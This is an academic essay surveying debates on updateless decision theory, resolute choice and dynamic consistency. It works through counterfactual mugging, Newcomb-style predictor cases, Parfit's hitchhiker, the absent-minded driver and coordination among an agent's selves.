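On the Second-Order Approach, the agent keeps its ordinary preferences but also has a higher-order preference for steadfastness, which moves it to carry out its plans. Gustafsson replies that a preference strong enough to determine what the agent does is part of what it prefers overall. The approach resembles McAllister's reading of updateless agents as deontologists, who want to act rightly. Nothing in the formula for choosing a policy corresponds to such a wish.

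The Fine-Grained Approach builds the concern for plans into the outcomes, so keeping A by sticking to a plan is a different outcome from just keeping A. Gustafsson asks why the agent should care at the last step about a plan it adopted at the first, since merely having made a decision gives it no reason to stand by it. He argues that an agent swayed by the thought that it could have had something for free is caring about a sunk cost.

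The updateless agent doesn't depend on this kind of loyalty. It pays Omega without ever having adopted a plan, so it has no earlier decision to be loyal to. Its choice depends on what its policy yields on heads, so it would refuse to pay if the prize were $50 instead of $10,000.

On the Conservative Approach, an agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to, so it never acts against its preferences. But Gustafsson doubts that deviating is irrational when the agent has no preference either way. The approach could matter for an agent that cannot rank two options. It doesn't help with Omega, because an agent that judges only what it can still get will prefer to keep its $100.

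### What the dilemma assumes

Gustafsson has to assume separability to show that paying is irrational. He says that the agent's earlier reasons for its plan no longer matter once it can act on them only at a loss. That is true if the agent should consider only what it can still reach, but an updateless agent denies this. McClennen would add that an appeal to intuition cannot settle this, because people who reject separability have intuitions too.

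Someone could accept this and still argue that paying reveals a new preference. That argument depends on a different assumption, that an agent's preferences on tails only rank the final outcomes it can still reach. Those outcomes are losing $100 and keeping it, so on this assumption the agent prefers not to pay. But the updateless agent ranks whole policies, and it ranks paying above refusing both before and after the toss. If we count this ranking as its preference, it never prefers to deviate, so it can pay without acting against its preferences or revising them.

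Gustafsson's definition of the Revision Approach supports this reply, because he describes an agent that would have preferred to deviate if it had not adopted the plan. An agent that has always been updateless would not have preferred to deviate at any point. Its preferences differ from an updating agent's when the coin lands tails, but this difference does not mean that either agent's preferences have changed.

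A defender of the dilemma can say that an agent who gives weight to money on heads, while knowing the coin landed tails, has a concern about the world that belongs in the description of the outcomes. If so, the updateless agent's preferences are strange, but they have not changed.

The dilemma has more force against agents that convert to updateless choice, and the timing of the conversion matters. Suppose an updating agent becomes updateless before the toss. It already prefers a policy of paying, so the conversion leaves that preference in place and only prevents a later reversal. If it instead sees tails, updates, wants to keep its $100, and only then decides to pay, it must either act against a preference it actually has or give that preference up. Commitment therefore looks much more like a change of preferences when the agent already knows the game's outcome.

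### A standard that changes with the agent

Thoma asks by what standard a plan can be best. Decision theorists usually assume that an agent acts rationally if it does well by its own preferences over outcomes, an assumption she calls preference-based instrumental rationality. If it is correct, she argues, Gauthier's argument fails in cases of temptation. After the first episode, the woman no longer thinks that the best way of deliberating is one that makes her stop. Even if she wants to resist every future temptation, a rule that makes an exception for today would satisfy her present preferences better than a rule without one.

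The farmers are different, because each of them wants the same things throughout. In counterfactual mugging, the agent also wants money both before and after the toss, but its probabilities change if it updates on seeing tails, and judging a way of deliberating requires probabilities as well as utilities. Always paying is better than always refusing by the prior, but by the revised probabilities the best rule is to pay in every such game except this one. Omega would have foreseen the exception and withheld the prize on heads, but the agent now gives heads a probability of zero.

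So an agent can have a constant utility function and still change the standard by which it judges its policies. The updateless agent keeps the standard fixed by always using its prior. Gauthier's argument alone can't justify that, because updating and updateless agents disagree about whether to judge by the prior.

Thoma also rejects McClennen's idea that resoluteness is cooperation among an agent's selves. If the selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to the plan. She compares the later self to a farmer who comes back from a break to find that a neighbour has harvested the rest of his field, hoping for help in return. If the farmer doesn't care about being nice, he has no instrumental reason to return help he never asked for. The self that sees tails is in a similar position, except that it hasn't received any help. If the selves are instead stages of one person, then she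 has changed her mind, and her new preferences replace the old ones.

One can instead drop the assumption that preferences set the standard for rational choice. Perhaps the woman's deeper desires are stable and her wish for a second episode misrepresents them. Then stopping is rational because it is what she really wants, and Thoma concludes that arguments about plans become redundant. Similarly, someone who has always cared about people in worlds that might have been would have a direct reason to pay Omega and wouldn't need to be resolute.

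There is one exception, which arises when an agent's deeper desires permit several rankings without favouring any of them. Thoma thinks such an agent may have reason to keep to one ranking, because switching can leave it with something worse on all of them, such as a coffee break with no television. This may describe people who have no settled view about how much their unrealised selves matter. They could keep the ranking they had before the toss without changing their deeper desires. Thoma is not sure that this special case is even coherent.

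### Self-control and the unity of the self

Rabinowicz is more sympathetic to resolute choice than Gustafsson is. He denies that following a plan is an extra option missing from the decision tree. He writes that a resolute agent "is not a robot". It makes each choice as it comes and could deviate every time.

He nevertheless denies that rationality requires resoluteness. People differ in how far they can control their later choices, and they usually find it easier over short periods. Rabinowicz holds that whether a decision is rational depends on what the agent believes and values at the time. He compares an agent that lacks self-control to a married couple with shared property. Of three things they might own, the wife prefers y to x and x to z, while the husband prefers z to y. A trader can get the wife to swap x for y, the husband to swap y for z, and the wife to swap z for x, collecting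 a payment each time. The couple end up with x again but less money, although neither of them has irrational preferences.

Rabinowicz's own proposal, which he calls wise choice, is that an agent should adopt the best of the plans it would expect to carry out if it adopted them. Resolute agents have more such plans to choose from. Before the toss, an agent that can trust itself to pay Omega should plan to pay. An agent that knows it would keep the money does not have that option, and by Rabinowicz's standard it makes no mistake when it refuses to pay. If he is right, an agent's ability to act on a policy depends partly on self-control, and two agents with the same values may differ in how much they have.

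Piper gives resoluteness a more central place. In one of her examples, Phoebe resolves to drive her sick friend Timothy to the hospital, but later feels inclined to pay for a limousine instead, which would leave her better off overall. Piper thinks Phoebe has a reason to drive him even if doing so doesn't maximise her utility, because keeping her resolution preserves a coherent self over time. Piper argues that Phoebe must already be a unified self to have any tastes at all, and that she couldn't aim at that unity as a goal, so her reason isn't a taste for consistency.

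For Piper, resolute choice is therefore choice on one's genuine preferences, which are rankings that an agent applies consistently over time, remembering how it compared the options before. On this account, Phoebe needs no new preference to keep her resolution, because her passing inclination to deviate was never a genuine preference. Piper extends the requirement to cases where the agent made no resolution. Even if Phoebe had never resolved to drive Timothy, Piper thinks she should act as though she had, because she committed herself long ago to being his friend.

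This comes close to what an updateless agent does, and Piper's standard can seem to count against updating agents. Her example of a failure is a dieter with circular preferences. He first prefers sticking to his diet over having his jaw wired shut, then prefers the wiring over breaking his diet, and finally prefers breaking his diet over sticking to it. An updating agent can have the same kind of cycle with Omega. Before the toss, it would rather pay voluntarily on tails than sign a contract that costs $1 and forces it to pay, and it would rather sign the contract than be an agent that refuses. After tails, it would rather refuse than pay.

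But Piper lets an agent depart from its earlier choices when it acquires additional information, and an updating agent can say that seeing the coin gave it such information. An updateless agent can answer that its policy already specified what to do on tails, so seeing tails gave it no reason to reconsider. McClennen's version allows the same answer, because he releases a resolute agent from its plan only if events don't unfold as it expected.

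## The view that a later self owes nothing to an earlier plan

Piper and McClennen both think that what a person resolved earlier, or would have resolved, can give her a reason to act now. The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), denies that a person's past attitudes have any such authority. A time-slice is a person at one moment. Hedden holds that what a time-slice ought to believe doesn't depend directly on what the same person believes at other times, and that she should treat her own past and future opinions as she would anyone else's.

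### One person, several deciders

Hedden imagines a physicist, Frank, who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. At a conference, a dozen other physicists each hold a different view. Frank seems irrational and the others don't, which suggests that a person owes herself a consistency that separate people don't owe one another. Hedden thinks the difference is instead that the physicists at the conference have different evidence, so they may reasonably disagree, while Frank's evidence stays the same when he changes his mind.

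Hedden's main argument uses a duplication much like the one in Christiano's story of the two Pauls. A machine in New York scans a traveller and destroys her body, and exact duplicates appear in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the traveller, but we can work out what the one in Los Angeles should believe when she learns something without settling that, because we only need to know her evidence. Hedden also argues that being rational means responding sensibly to one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state. On this view, an earlier plan can matter only through what it has left in the mind, such as a memory or a habit.

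That paper is about belief. Hedden (2013), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, applies similar reasoning to action, using an example from Derek Parfit. A twenty-year-old Russian nobleman is a fervent leftist who will inherit $100,000 at sixty. He knows that by then he will be a fervent rightist. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of the inheritance to left-wing causes, and at sixty he can give $50,000 to right-wing causes. Each self prefers to give regardless of what the other does, but both would rather make neither gift than make both, because the two gifts would cancel out.

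Hedden compares the two selves to prisoners who both defect. Both end up worse off than they might have been, but neither has reasoned badly. He holds that at any moment a person can only make a decision. A sequence of acts that depends on her later self's cooperation isn't one of her options, so we can't say she ought to have performed it.

Hedden's argument doesn't depend on the change in the nobleman's values. He also discusses bets offered over time that each look good when a bookmaker offers them but together guarantee a loss. He notes that the earlier and later selves in this case have the same interests and disagree only about how to promote them, yet he still treats them as two deciders. Someone who accepts his view can therefore defend an updating agent that refuses to pay Omega without saying whether seeing tails changed the agent's preferences.

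### What an intention can do

DiGiovanni bases his case against dynamic consistency on Hedden's view. In transparent Newcomb, only the later self has seen the boxes. It may need to coordinate with the earlier self, as it might with any other agent, but it chooses only its own act and should choose the best one by its own evidence. If the two selves' acts together leave them worse off, the loss results from two agents' decisions, and neither agent fully controlled it.

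One objection is that the agent could simply decide, before looking, to leave the small box. DiGiovanni accepts this if the decision actually binds the later self. An earlier self with that power should use it, and doesn't need an updateless theory to see why. But merely intending to leave the box neither binds the later self nor obliges it to comply, just as declaring support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

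DiGiovanni sees no independent reason to measure an agent's success from any standpoint but its own. He therefore questions the suggestion that the later self might leave the extra $1,000 because it will see that doing so is rational. If being rational means winning, the later self wins by taking the money, although the earlier self wins if the predictor expects the money to be left.

Another objection is that people always act some time after they decide to, so acting rationally seems to require following through on intentions. DiGiovanni replies that in the great majority of cases, either the agent learns nothing relevant in between, or the intention triggers the behaviour, so there is nothing left to decide. In transparent Newcomb, the agent learns something relevant and then still has a choice to make.

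DiGiovanni also grants that people often get their future selves to do unwelcome things. Someone who summons the willpower to go to the gym may find, once there, that going home would feel worse than exercising. Someone who has promised to keep a secret may later be sure she could tell it without being caught, but her conscience makes her not want to. In both cases, the later self has its own motive. He struggles to imagine motivating himself in the same way to leave $1,000 in an open box, especially if the box contained something he valued for its own sake.

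Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, gives decisions more power than this. On his account, a decision about tomorrow appears to have rational authority over the agent, and she remains in rational control when she acts on it, rather than being controlled by a mechanism. If he is right, an earlier self has a third option besides forcing the later self to act and leaving it to decide afresh. A follower of Hedden will ask why the later self should accept that authority after learning something the earlier self didn't know.

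### Best by which probabilities

An updateless theorist can reply that the later self is choosing a policy, not an act, and that leaving the small box is the policy that makes the most money, which the later self also wants. DiGiovanni answers that this policy is best only according to the prior, which leaves open what the boxes contain, whereas the later self has seen inside them. To call the policy best, the later self would have to rely on probabilities it no longer holds, and whether it should do so is what the two sides disagree about.

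Hedden's own theory of belief complicates this answer. He rejects the usual rule for updating, which requires a person to derive her new probabilities from her old ones, because it ties her to her past. He proposes instead that there is a single rational prior, P, and that her probability for a hypothesis H should always be P(H | E), where E is all the evidence she has at the time. Because this prior is a standard that applies to her at every moment, and doesn't belong to her earlier self, she could use it after seeing tails to rank policies without deferring to anyone.

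Denying the authority of past plans therefore doesn't by itself rule out updateless choice. To rule it out, one must also hold that an agent should consider all its evidence before comparing its options. DiGiovanni accepts this requirement, which updateless theorists reject, and Hedden's arguments about duplicates and personal identity don't show whether it is correct.

DiGiovanni accepts that an earlier self may have good reason to make its later self believe in updateless theory. This is consistent with his view, because he is proposing a standard of success, and an agent might do better by that standard without believing in it. But he worries that people will keep applying updateless reasoning where this justification is missing. Some writers use it to settle how an observer should reason about her place in the world, even when she had no earlier self who would have wanted to bind her.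 Others want to be updateless about logical facts, although nobody ever waited, before existing, to find out whether they would exist.

He also suspects that many supposed commitments are only intentions. An example shows what that could cost. Suppose Omega gives the $10,000 only to people who are more likely than not to pay on tails. A woman sincerely resolves to pay, but there is only a 30 per cent chance that she would go through with it. She gets nothing on heads, and under the prior her resolution costs her an average of

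½ × 0.3 × $100 = $15

She would do better to make no resolution at all.

### Binding or a new motive

If DiGiovanni is right, an agent that updates can come to behave like an updateless one in two ways. Something may prevent it from acting differently, which removes an option but can leave its goals unchanged. Or it may have a motive at the time of action that it would otherwise have lacked, as the person with the secret does.

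It is less clear whether persuading an agent that updateless choice is rational changes its preferences. The belief will motivate the agent only if it wants to do what is rational. If it already had this desire, it has changed only its mind about what rationality requires. If it acquires the desire along with the belief, it has a new motive.

A reader of DiGiovanni's post described an agent of the kind DiGiovanni seems to have in mind. It takes only the opaque box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, because it counts logical dependence, but it refuses to pay Omega. The reader said it refuses because the self who sees tails doesn't care about the other branch. That is closer to Christiano's explanation than to DiGiovanni's. In DiGiovanni's explanation, the later self wants the same things as before and is certain that paying won't achieve them.

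### Doing what you would have bound yourself to do

DiGiovanni tells his opponents to blame the earlier self's inability to bind the later self, rather than the later self for taking the $1,000. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) examines this kind of defence, beginning with a case that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne published in 2004. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, starting with half the apple, then a quarter, and so on, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, and each piece is worth its fraction of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10 units.

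Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, taking one more makes her slightly better off, because a single piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. So she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas refusing them all would have left her with 0. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden. Her preferences stay the same throughout, so an agent can fail to carry out the plan it would most like without any change in what it wants.

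Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve isn't irrational and that the ability to bind herself would simply have been useful. Meacham states the assumption behind this as the Binding Principle: if a decision theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against the theory.

Meacham rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself has extra acts to choose from, and so faces a different problem. To say that Eve would have been fine if she could bind herself is only to say that she would have been fine in a different situation. He accepts a weaker principle, that we can't fault a theory for a bad result if no theory could avoid it without binding. But this doesn't help the standard theories, because other rules avoid disaster without binding.

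One such rule tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. Meacham's 2009 draft calls it committal decision theory, and the version he published in 2010 calls it cohesive decision theory. The agent ranks complete strategies, and then does what the best one prescribes for her present situation. The value of a strategy s is

Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w)

where ic(w : s) is her initial probability for the world w on the supposition that she follows s, and iu(w) is the utility she initially gave to w. One can read the supposition causally or evidentially.

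This is very close to updateless choice, since what the agent has learned doesn't affect how she ranks the strategies. Unlike McClennen's and Gauthier's proposals, the rule doesn't require her to have made a plan or commitment. On the evidential reading, she pays Omega even if she first hears of the game after the toss. However, the rule doesn't account for logical dependence separately, and it uses her initial utilities as well as her initial probabilities.

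Meacham's first formula uses the agent's initial utilities, so someone whose values have changed would keep acting on the old ones. His second formula uses the agent's current utilities and her present beliefs about what her initial probabilities were. Applying both formulas to the Omega and nobleman cases, with the nobleman's outlook at twenty treated as his initial one, separates two things an agent might hold fixed, her initial probabilities and her initial utilities.

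| Rule | After Omega's coin lands tails | The nobleman at sixty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard updating theory | refuses to pay | gives to the right |
| Initial probabilities, initial utilities | pays | gives nothing to the right |
| Initial probabilities, current utilities | pays | gives to the right |

An agent can therefore judge policies by its prior without pursuing goals it has given up. The second formula also meets Hedden's requirement, since it uses only what the agent now believes and wants.

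Meacham considers the objection that an agent should act on her current probabilities, not her initial ones. He replies that this begs the question if "should" means what the standard theory prescribes, and that if it means what his own rule prescribes, the agent is already doing what she should. DiGiovanni accuses updateless theorists of begging the question in the same way, and both accusations seem fair. Meacham thinks we have to compare the theories by how intuitive their verdicts are.

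He admits that his rule has some strange results. For example, a woman with a drinking problem enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but believes that she will probably start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under his rule she should go. The rule ranks strategies by how well things would turn out if she followed them, without accounting for the chance that she won't. DiGiovanni worries about this gap between intention and commitment.

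### The great commitment and the Bomb

Meacham says it is rational for the agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. Elias Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, suggests that updateless theorists could drop that claim and keep nearly everything else. He starts with a blackmail case in which Omega threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless you pay $100. Omega loses something by making the threat, and it made the threat only because it predicted that you would pay. Everyone agrees that you should commit yourself beforehand to refusing, if you can. Schmied proposes that you commit yourself now to doing, in every future case, whatever it would have been good to commit to. He calls this form of late commitment the great commitment.

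On this account, decision theory studies which choices are rational, and commitment theory studies how people should make their future selves act irrationally. When Schmied's traveller stands at the cash machine after a driver has rescued him from the desert, he still wishes he could keep his money and still thinks paying is irrational. He pays because he can't imagine doing otherwise.

Schmied tests the idea on a version of the Bomb case that he adapted from William MacAskill. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two transparent boxes. The right one contains a glitter bomb, which will leave you with hours of cleaning. Omega, now long dead, predicted what you would do on seeing a real bomb in the left one. If it predicted that you would take the right box, it put a bomb in the left one. Otherwise, it put nothing there. Omega errs once in a trillion trillion cases.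 You see a bomb in the left box, and you will burn to death if you take that box.

| What you would do on seeing a bomb | Omega predicts correctly | Omega errs (1 in 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | it is empty, and you take it unharmed | it holds a bomb, and you burn to death |
| Take the right box | you spend hours cleaning | the left box is empty, and you take it unharmed |

Judged by the prior, taking the left box is better unless burning to death is more than about 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. Functional decision theory therefore recommends taking it, even when the bomb is visible. MacAskill regards this as a decisive objection to the theory. Schmied notes that someone who would never accept even that small a risk of burning to death can substitute a milder harm in the example.

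In Schmied's telling, the man who has made the great commitment panics, works through these odds, and realises what his past self would have chosen. He lunges for the right box but stops with his hand inches away. He feels that taking it would betray his past self and that he would hate himself for it, so after another hour he takes the left box and dies.

Part of this story reads like binding, since something stops his hand, but his fear of hating himself reads like a new preference. If he would rather burn than live with having betrayed himself, an ordinary updating agent with the same feelings would also take the left box, and his choice is not irrational. Schmied's general description fits a motive better than binding. He thinks the great commitment is a psychological change that gives a person a new sense of acting correctly, something like loyalty to a past self.

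Schmied considers such a change possible because people already do similar things, such as getting themselves up early by telling themselves to the night before. DiGiovanni's point about the gym applies here, since getting up early goes against our inclinations far less than taking a box with a bomb in it. Schmied concedes that whether anyone could be this loyal when their life is at stake is an empirical question.

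### Loyalty and concern for other selves

Under the translation into caring weights, an agent might take the left box because it cares about the worlds where Omega predicts correctly, in which its policy spares it the cleaning. Schmied's man doesn't mention wanting to improve those worlds. He wants to keep faith with a past self who actually existed. McAllister's deontologist would take the left box in order to have acted rightly.

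These motives need different strengths. Suppose burning to death is a billion times as bad as the cleaning. An agent moved by concern must then care at least a billion times as much about the world where Omega is right as about the one where Omega errs, and the prior odds give a far larger weight than that. A loyal agent needs an aversion to betrayal that outweighs the difference between burning and cleaning. It can use the odds to work out what its past self would have chosen, but they don't strengthen its loyalty.

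The motives also have different objects, since someone who came into existence after Omega's toss would have no past self to be loyal to but could still care about how things go on heads. Schmied could say that this person should do what it would have been good to commit to, had anyone been there to commit. That would extend his theory to the cases where DiGiovanni finds no earlier self, but the motive would no longer be loyalty to anybody.

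Even if becoming updateless changes an agent's preferences, we don't yet know what the new preferences are, because the algebra can represent the agent's choices as concern for unreal worlds whatever the agent's actual motive.

Wei Dai objected to Schmied's proposal in the comments on the post. He didn't want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational while there was still hope of a more elegant account, in which people always do what is rational. Schmied answered that rationality could have two sides, one for decisions and the other for commitments. Dai was willing to consider this but thought a compromise adopted to win people over could leave everyone more confused later.

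Schmied also treats commitment theory as a starting point rather than the final truth. He presents it that way in *Decision theory and metaphysics*, a series of posts that goes on to argue that updateless theory needs certain metaphysical claims and that those claims are true. One commenter on the Bomb case offered an example of such a claim, that taking the left box doesn't change the past the agent has seen but can settle that this past always had negligible weight compared with the other possibilities. On this view, the agent doesn't need loyalty, because its choice still affects something that matters to it.

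### Why not simply pay?

In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses Parfit's hitchhiker to make the case for the updateless agent. In the desert, Carlsmith would gladly set up a costly device to make himself pay, such as a bomb that would blow off his arm in the city if he didn't. He asks why, if he would go to such trouble to make sure he pays, he shouldn't save the expense and just pay.

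Updating has a real disadvantage. A traveller who updates needs a commitment device to be rescued, so he must buy one, and he dies if none is available. An updateless traveller is rescued without one. Nobody in the dispute denies that being updateless would be useful.

DiGiovanni answers by asking why your mother wouldn't burn $5 if the driver demanded it. Suppose she wants you to survive as much as you do, and she meets you and the driver, who is frail and harmless, after you reach the city. She wouldn't burn the money, since you are already safe and burning it wouldn't make you any safer. DiGiovanni thinks the self in the city is in the same position. The earlier self's wish to have it pay is no more a reason for it to pay than the driver's demand is for your mother to burn the money.

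The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that shared values alone should make the later self pay. But the driver saved the traveller because he predicted what the traveller would do, and DiGiovanni doesn't say that the driver predicted anything about the mother. If the driver would have left you in the desert unless he had predicted that she would burn the $5, an updateless mother would burn it, for the same reason that an updateless traveller pays. An updating mother would keep it, because she can see that you are safe.

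## Whether concern for other selves is enough to coordinate them

In counterfactual mugging, only one self chooses, and an updating agent that cares about its other selves by the right amounts can make the same choice as an updateless agent. It does so less reliably when several selves must each choose and the payoff depends on the combination of their choices.

### Two cards and two buttons

Suppose Omega tosses a fair coin and shows the agent a red card on heads or a green card on tails. The agent then presses button A or button B. Omega has also predicted which button the agent would have pressed on seeing the other card. The table shows the prize, which is the same whichever way the coin lands.

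| | Would press A on green | Would press B on green |
|---|---|---|
| Would press A on red | 10 | 0 |
| Would press B on red | 0 | 5 |

An updateless agent compares the four policies and presses A on either card.

Now take an updating agent that has seen red and cares about the green world as much as its own, as the prior odds here require. Assume for the moment that it treats the green self's choice as independent of its own. If it expects the green self to press B, it does best to press B too. The green self, expecting B from the red self, presses B for the same reason. Both predict correctly and care enough about each other's world, but the prize is only 5.

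If the red self assigns probability q to the green self pressing A, it should press A when 10q > 5(1 − q), that is, when q is above one third. Caring more about the green world multiplies both sides by the same number, so the threshold doesn't change.

The loss can be much larger. Fallenstein's *SUDT* discusses a case in which Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin that has a one in a thousand chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, Omega asks everyone to answer H or T, and the world survives only if they all answer H. If it lands tails, Omega asks one person chosen at random, and the world survives only if that person answers T. Everyone wants the world to survive, and the best policy is for everyone to answer T, which saves it 99.9 per cent of the time.

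But suppose everyone is going to answer H, so that the world has one chance in a thousand. If one person switched to T, she would eliminate the world's chance on heads, and on tails Omega would ask her only one time in a million, so the world's chances would fall to about one in a million. At least 1,002 people would have to switch together to raise them above one in a thousand. This calculation uses the prior throughout, so refusing to update does not help if each person evaluates only her own answer.

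### What shared concern achieves

Shared concern makes the best policy stable, in that no self can do better by departing from it alone. Suppose that every self values outcomes by the same weights and that a policy has the highest value under the prior. If one self could do better by departing alone, the policy that included that departure would have a higher value, so the original policy would not be the best. Game theorists call such a stable combination of choices a Nash equilibrium.

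In the two-button case, pressing A on both cards is stable, but so is pressing B on both. Changed preferences can therefore explain why an agent keeps to the best policy once all its selves expect it, but not how they came to expect it rather than a worse one.

### The absent-minded driver

This argument needs more care when an agent may face the same choice twice without knowing it. The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. If he misses both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. He can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one.

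If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is

p² + 4p(1 − p)

This is highest when p is 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3.

With this plan, he reaches the second intersection two thirds as often as the first, so when he reaches an intersection, he should think it is the first with probability 3/5. If he holds that probability fixed and reconsiders what to do at both intersections, he would prefer to continue with probability 1/3, which seems to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. But this change would lower the plan's value at the start from 4/3 to 1. The calculation is mistaken because it double-counts the journeys on which he reaches both intersections.

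Piccione and Rubinstein stress that the absent-minded driver's preferences over outcomes stay constant and that he always knew he would reach an intersection. So someone can be tempted to abandon a good plan even if their values haven't changed and they haven't learned how a coin landed.

The pull disappears if the driver reconsiders only his present act and assumes that he will follow the plan at the other intersection. Exiting is worth

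3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

and continuing is worth

3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an optimal plan always passes this test.

Aumann, Hart and Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that this is the right way to reason at an intersection and that there is no paradox. The driver controls only what he does at his current intersection, and they think he can coordinate his acts only when planning, before he sets out. In a reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein ask why the driver should assume that he changes his mind only once, when he may soon be in identical circumstances. Wei Dai, in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asks why the driver shouldn't work out the plan again at each intersection and follow it, as an updateless agent would.

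Dai's question matters because bad plans can pass the same test. In a comment on *CDT=EDT=UDT*, a post about how far the rival decision theories agree, Dai changes the payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving on. The driver should obviously never exit. But if he expects always to exit, he concludes that he is at the first intersection and that if he continued, he would leave at the second exit and get 0. So he exits now and gets 1. The table also shows a third plan that passes.

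| Planned chance of continuing | Value at the start | Value of exiting now | Value of continuing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.875 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

Continuing with probability 1/4 is the driver's worst possible plan, but if he expects to follow it, he has no reason to do anything else.

### Theorems about forgetful agents

Jessica Taylor proved a general version of the driver's result in a 2016 forum post, *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. Her agent moves through a series of states, and in each one it observes and acts but remembers nothing from earlier states. The driver's problem has this form. So do both versions of Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, if the predictor runs a copy of the agent.

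"CDT" in Taylor's title is causal decision theory, and "SIA" is the self-indication assumption, a rule for agents who don't know where they are. The agent here uses this rule to weight each state by how often it expects to be there when making its present observation. The driver's 3/5 and 2/5 are such weights. By the theorem, every policy an updateless agent could choose is one that a causal agent with these beliefs could follow without wanting to deviate.

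The proof makes a small change to a policy, so that after one observation the agent takes one act slightly more often and another slightly less. The effect on the policy's total value is proportional to the gain a causal agent would calculate from switching between those acts. If the causal agent sees a gain, the small change improves the policy, so the policy wasn't optimal. Taylor notes that a policy can offer the causal agent no such gain and still not be optimal, for the same reason that some equilibria are bad for everyone even in games where all the players want the same thing.

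In counterfactual mugging, the theorem lets an agent imitate updateless choice without caring about unreal worlds. When Omega asks for the $100, the agent assigns probability one half to being the copy that Omega runs if the coin lands heads. Paying then has an even chance of causing someone outside the simulation to receive $10,000, so a causal agent pays if it cares about that person as it does about itself. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, discuss the same reasoning in Newcomb's problem, where an agent that may be in the predictor's simulation could take one box to cause the predictor to fill it.

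Christiano's remark that such doubts would make causal, evidential and updateless agents act alike therefore needs a qualification. Without indexical preferences, all three agents can follow the best policy, but the causal agent can also settle on a worse one.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer extended the comparison to evidential agents in their 2022 paper *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?* *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) restates their result. Every policy that is best by the prior is stable for an evidential agent, and every policy stable for an evidential agent is also stable for a causal one. The evidential agent assumes that whatever it does now, it does every time it is in a situation it can't distinguish from this one, while the causal agent assumes it will depart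 from its policy only this once.

Their example shows that neither implication holds in reverse. A forgetful player first chooses L, C or R. Choosing L leads to a second choice that she can't distinguish from the first. Choosing R at either point leads to a choice between X and Y. She gets 5 for choosing L, then R, then X, and 1 for choosing R immediately, then Y. She gets nothing for any other sequence.

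| Policy | Value by the prior | Stable for a causal agent | Stable for an evidential agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, and X if the choice arises | 0 | yes | no |
| R, then Y | 1 | yes | yes |
| L or R with equal chances, then X | 1.25 | yes | yes |

A causal agent following the first policy sees that she can't earn the 5 by departing from it only once. An evidential agent gets out of that policy by choosing between L and R at random whenever she faces the first kind of choice. But she can get stuck at the second policy, because improving on it requires changing what she does in two situations that she can tell apart.

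Tewolde and colleagues also show that the policies stable for an evidential agent are exactly the Nash equilibria of a game with one player for each situation the agent can distinguish and the same payoff for every player. Even though these players share every goal, they can still end up with a payoff of 1 instead of 1.25.

In some problems, this cannot happen. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015) considers cases where the total payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each decision. The coupons sold to Sleeping Beauty were like this if she counted her total winnings. In such cases, a causal agent who weights situations by how often they occur always maximises the expected payout under the prior. What one self should do doesn't depend on what the others do, so shared concern combined with suitable beliefs is enough.

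An agent's beliefs also have to match her decision theory. In one of Conitzer's examples, Left pays Beauty 5 on heads, and Right pays her 2 at each of her two awakenings on tails. Under the prior, the expected payoff is 2.5 for Left and 2 for Right. An evidential agent who gives tails a probability of two thirds values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3. She chooses Right because she counts the second awakening in both her probability and her payoff.

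### Dai's correction

In 2010, Dai changed his theory from choosing single outputs to choosing whole policies to solve a coordination problem. He had first assumed that separate choices of output would add up to the best overall policy, because the algorithm accounted for logical dependence between its instances. He gave a counterexample in his post *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*.

Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. Copy 1 can ask what would happen if their shared algorithm returned A on input 1, but that depends on what it returns on input 2. If copy 1 assumes that the other copy will choose as it does, both options look worthless.

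Under the amended theory, each copy sets its number aside and compares whole mappings from inputs to outputs. Both run the same search, so they reach the same mapping and take different options. Two mappings are equally good here, so the copies also need the same way to break the tie, such as alphabetical order. *SUDT* concedes that when several policies are optimal and the people can't talk to one another, it may be unclear how they should choose.

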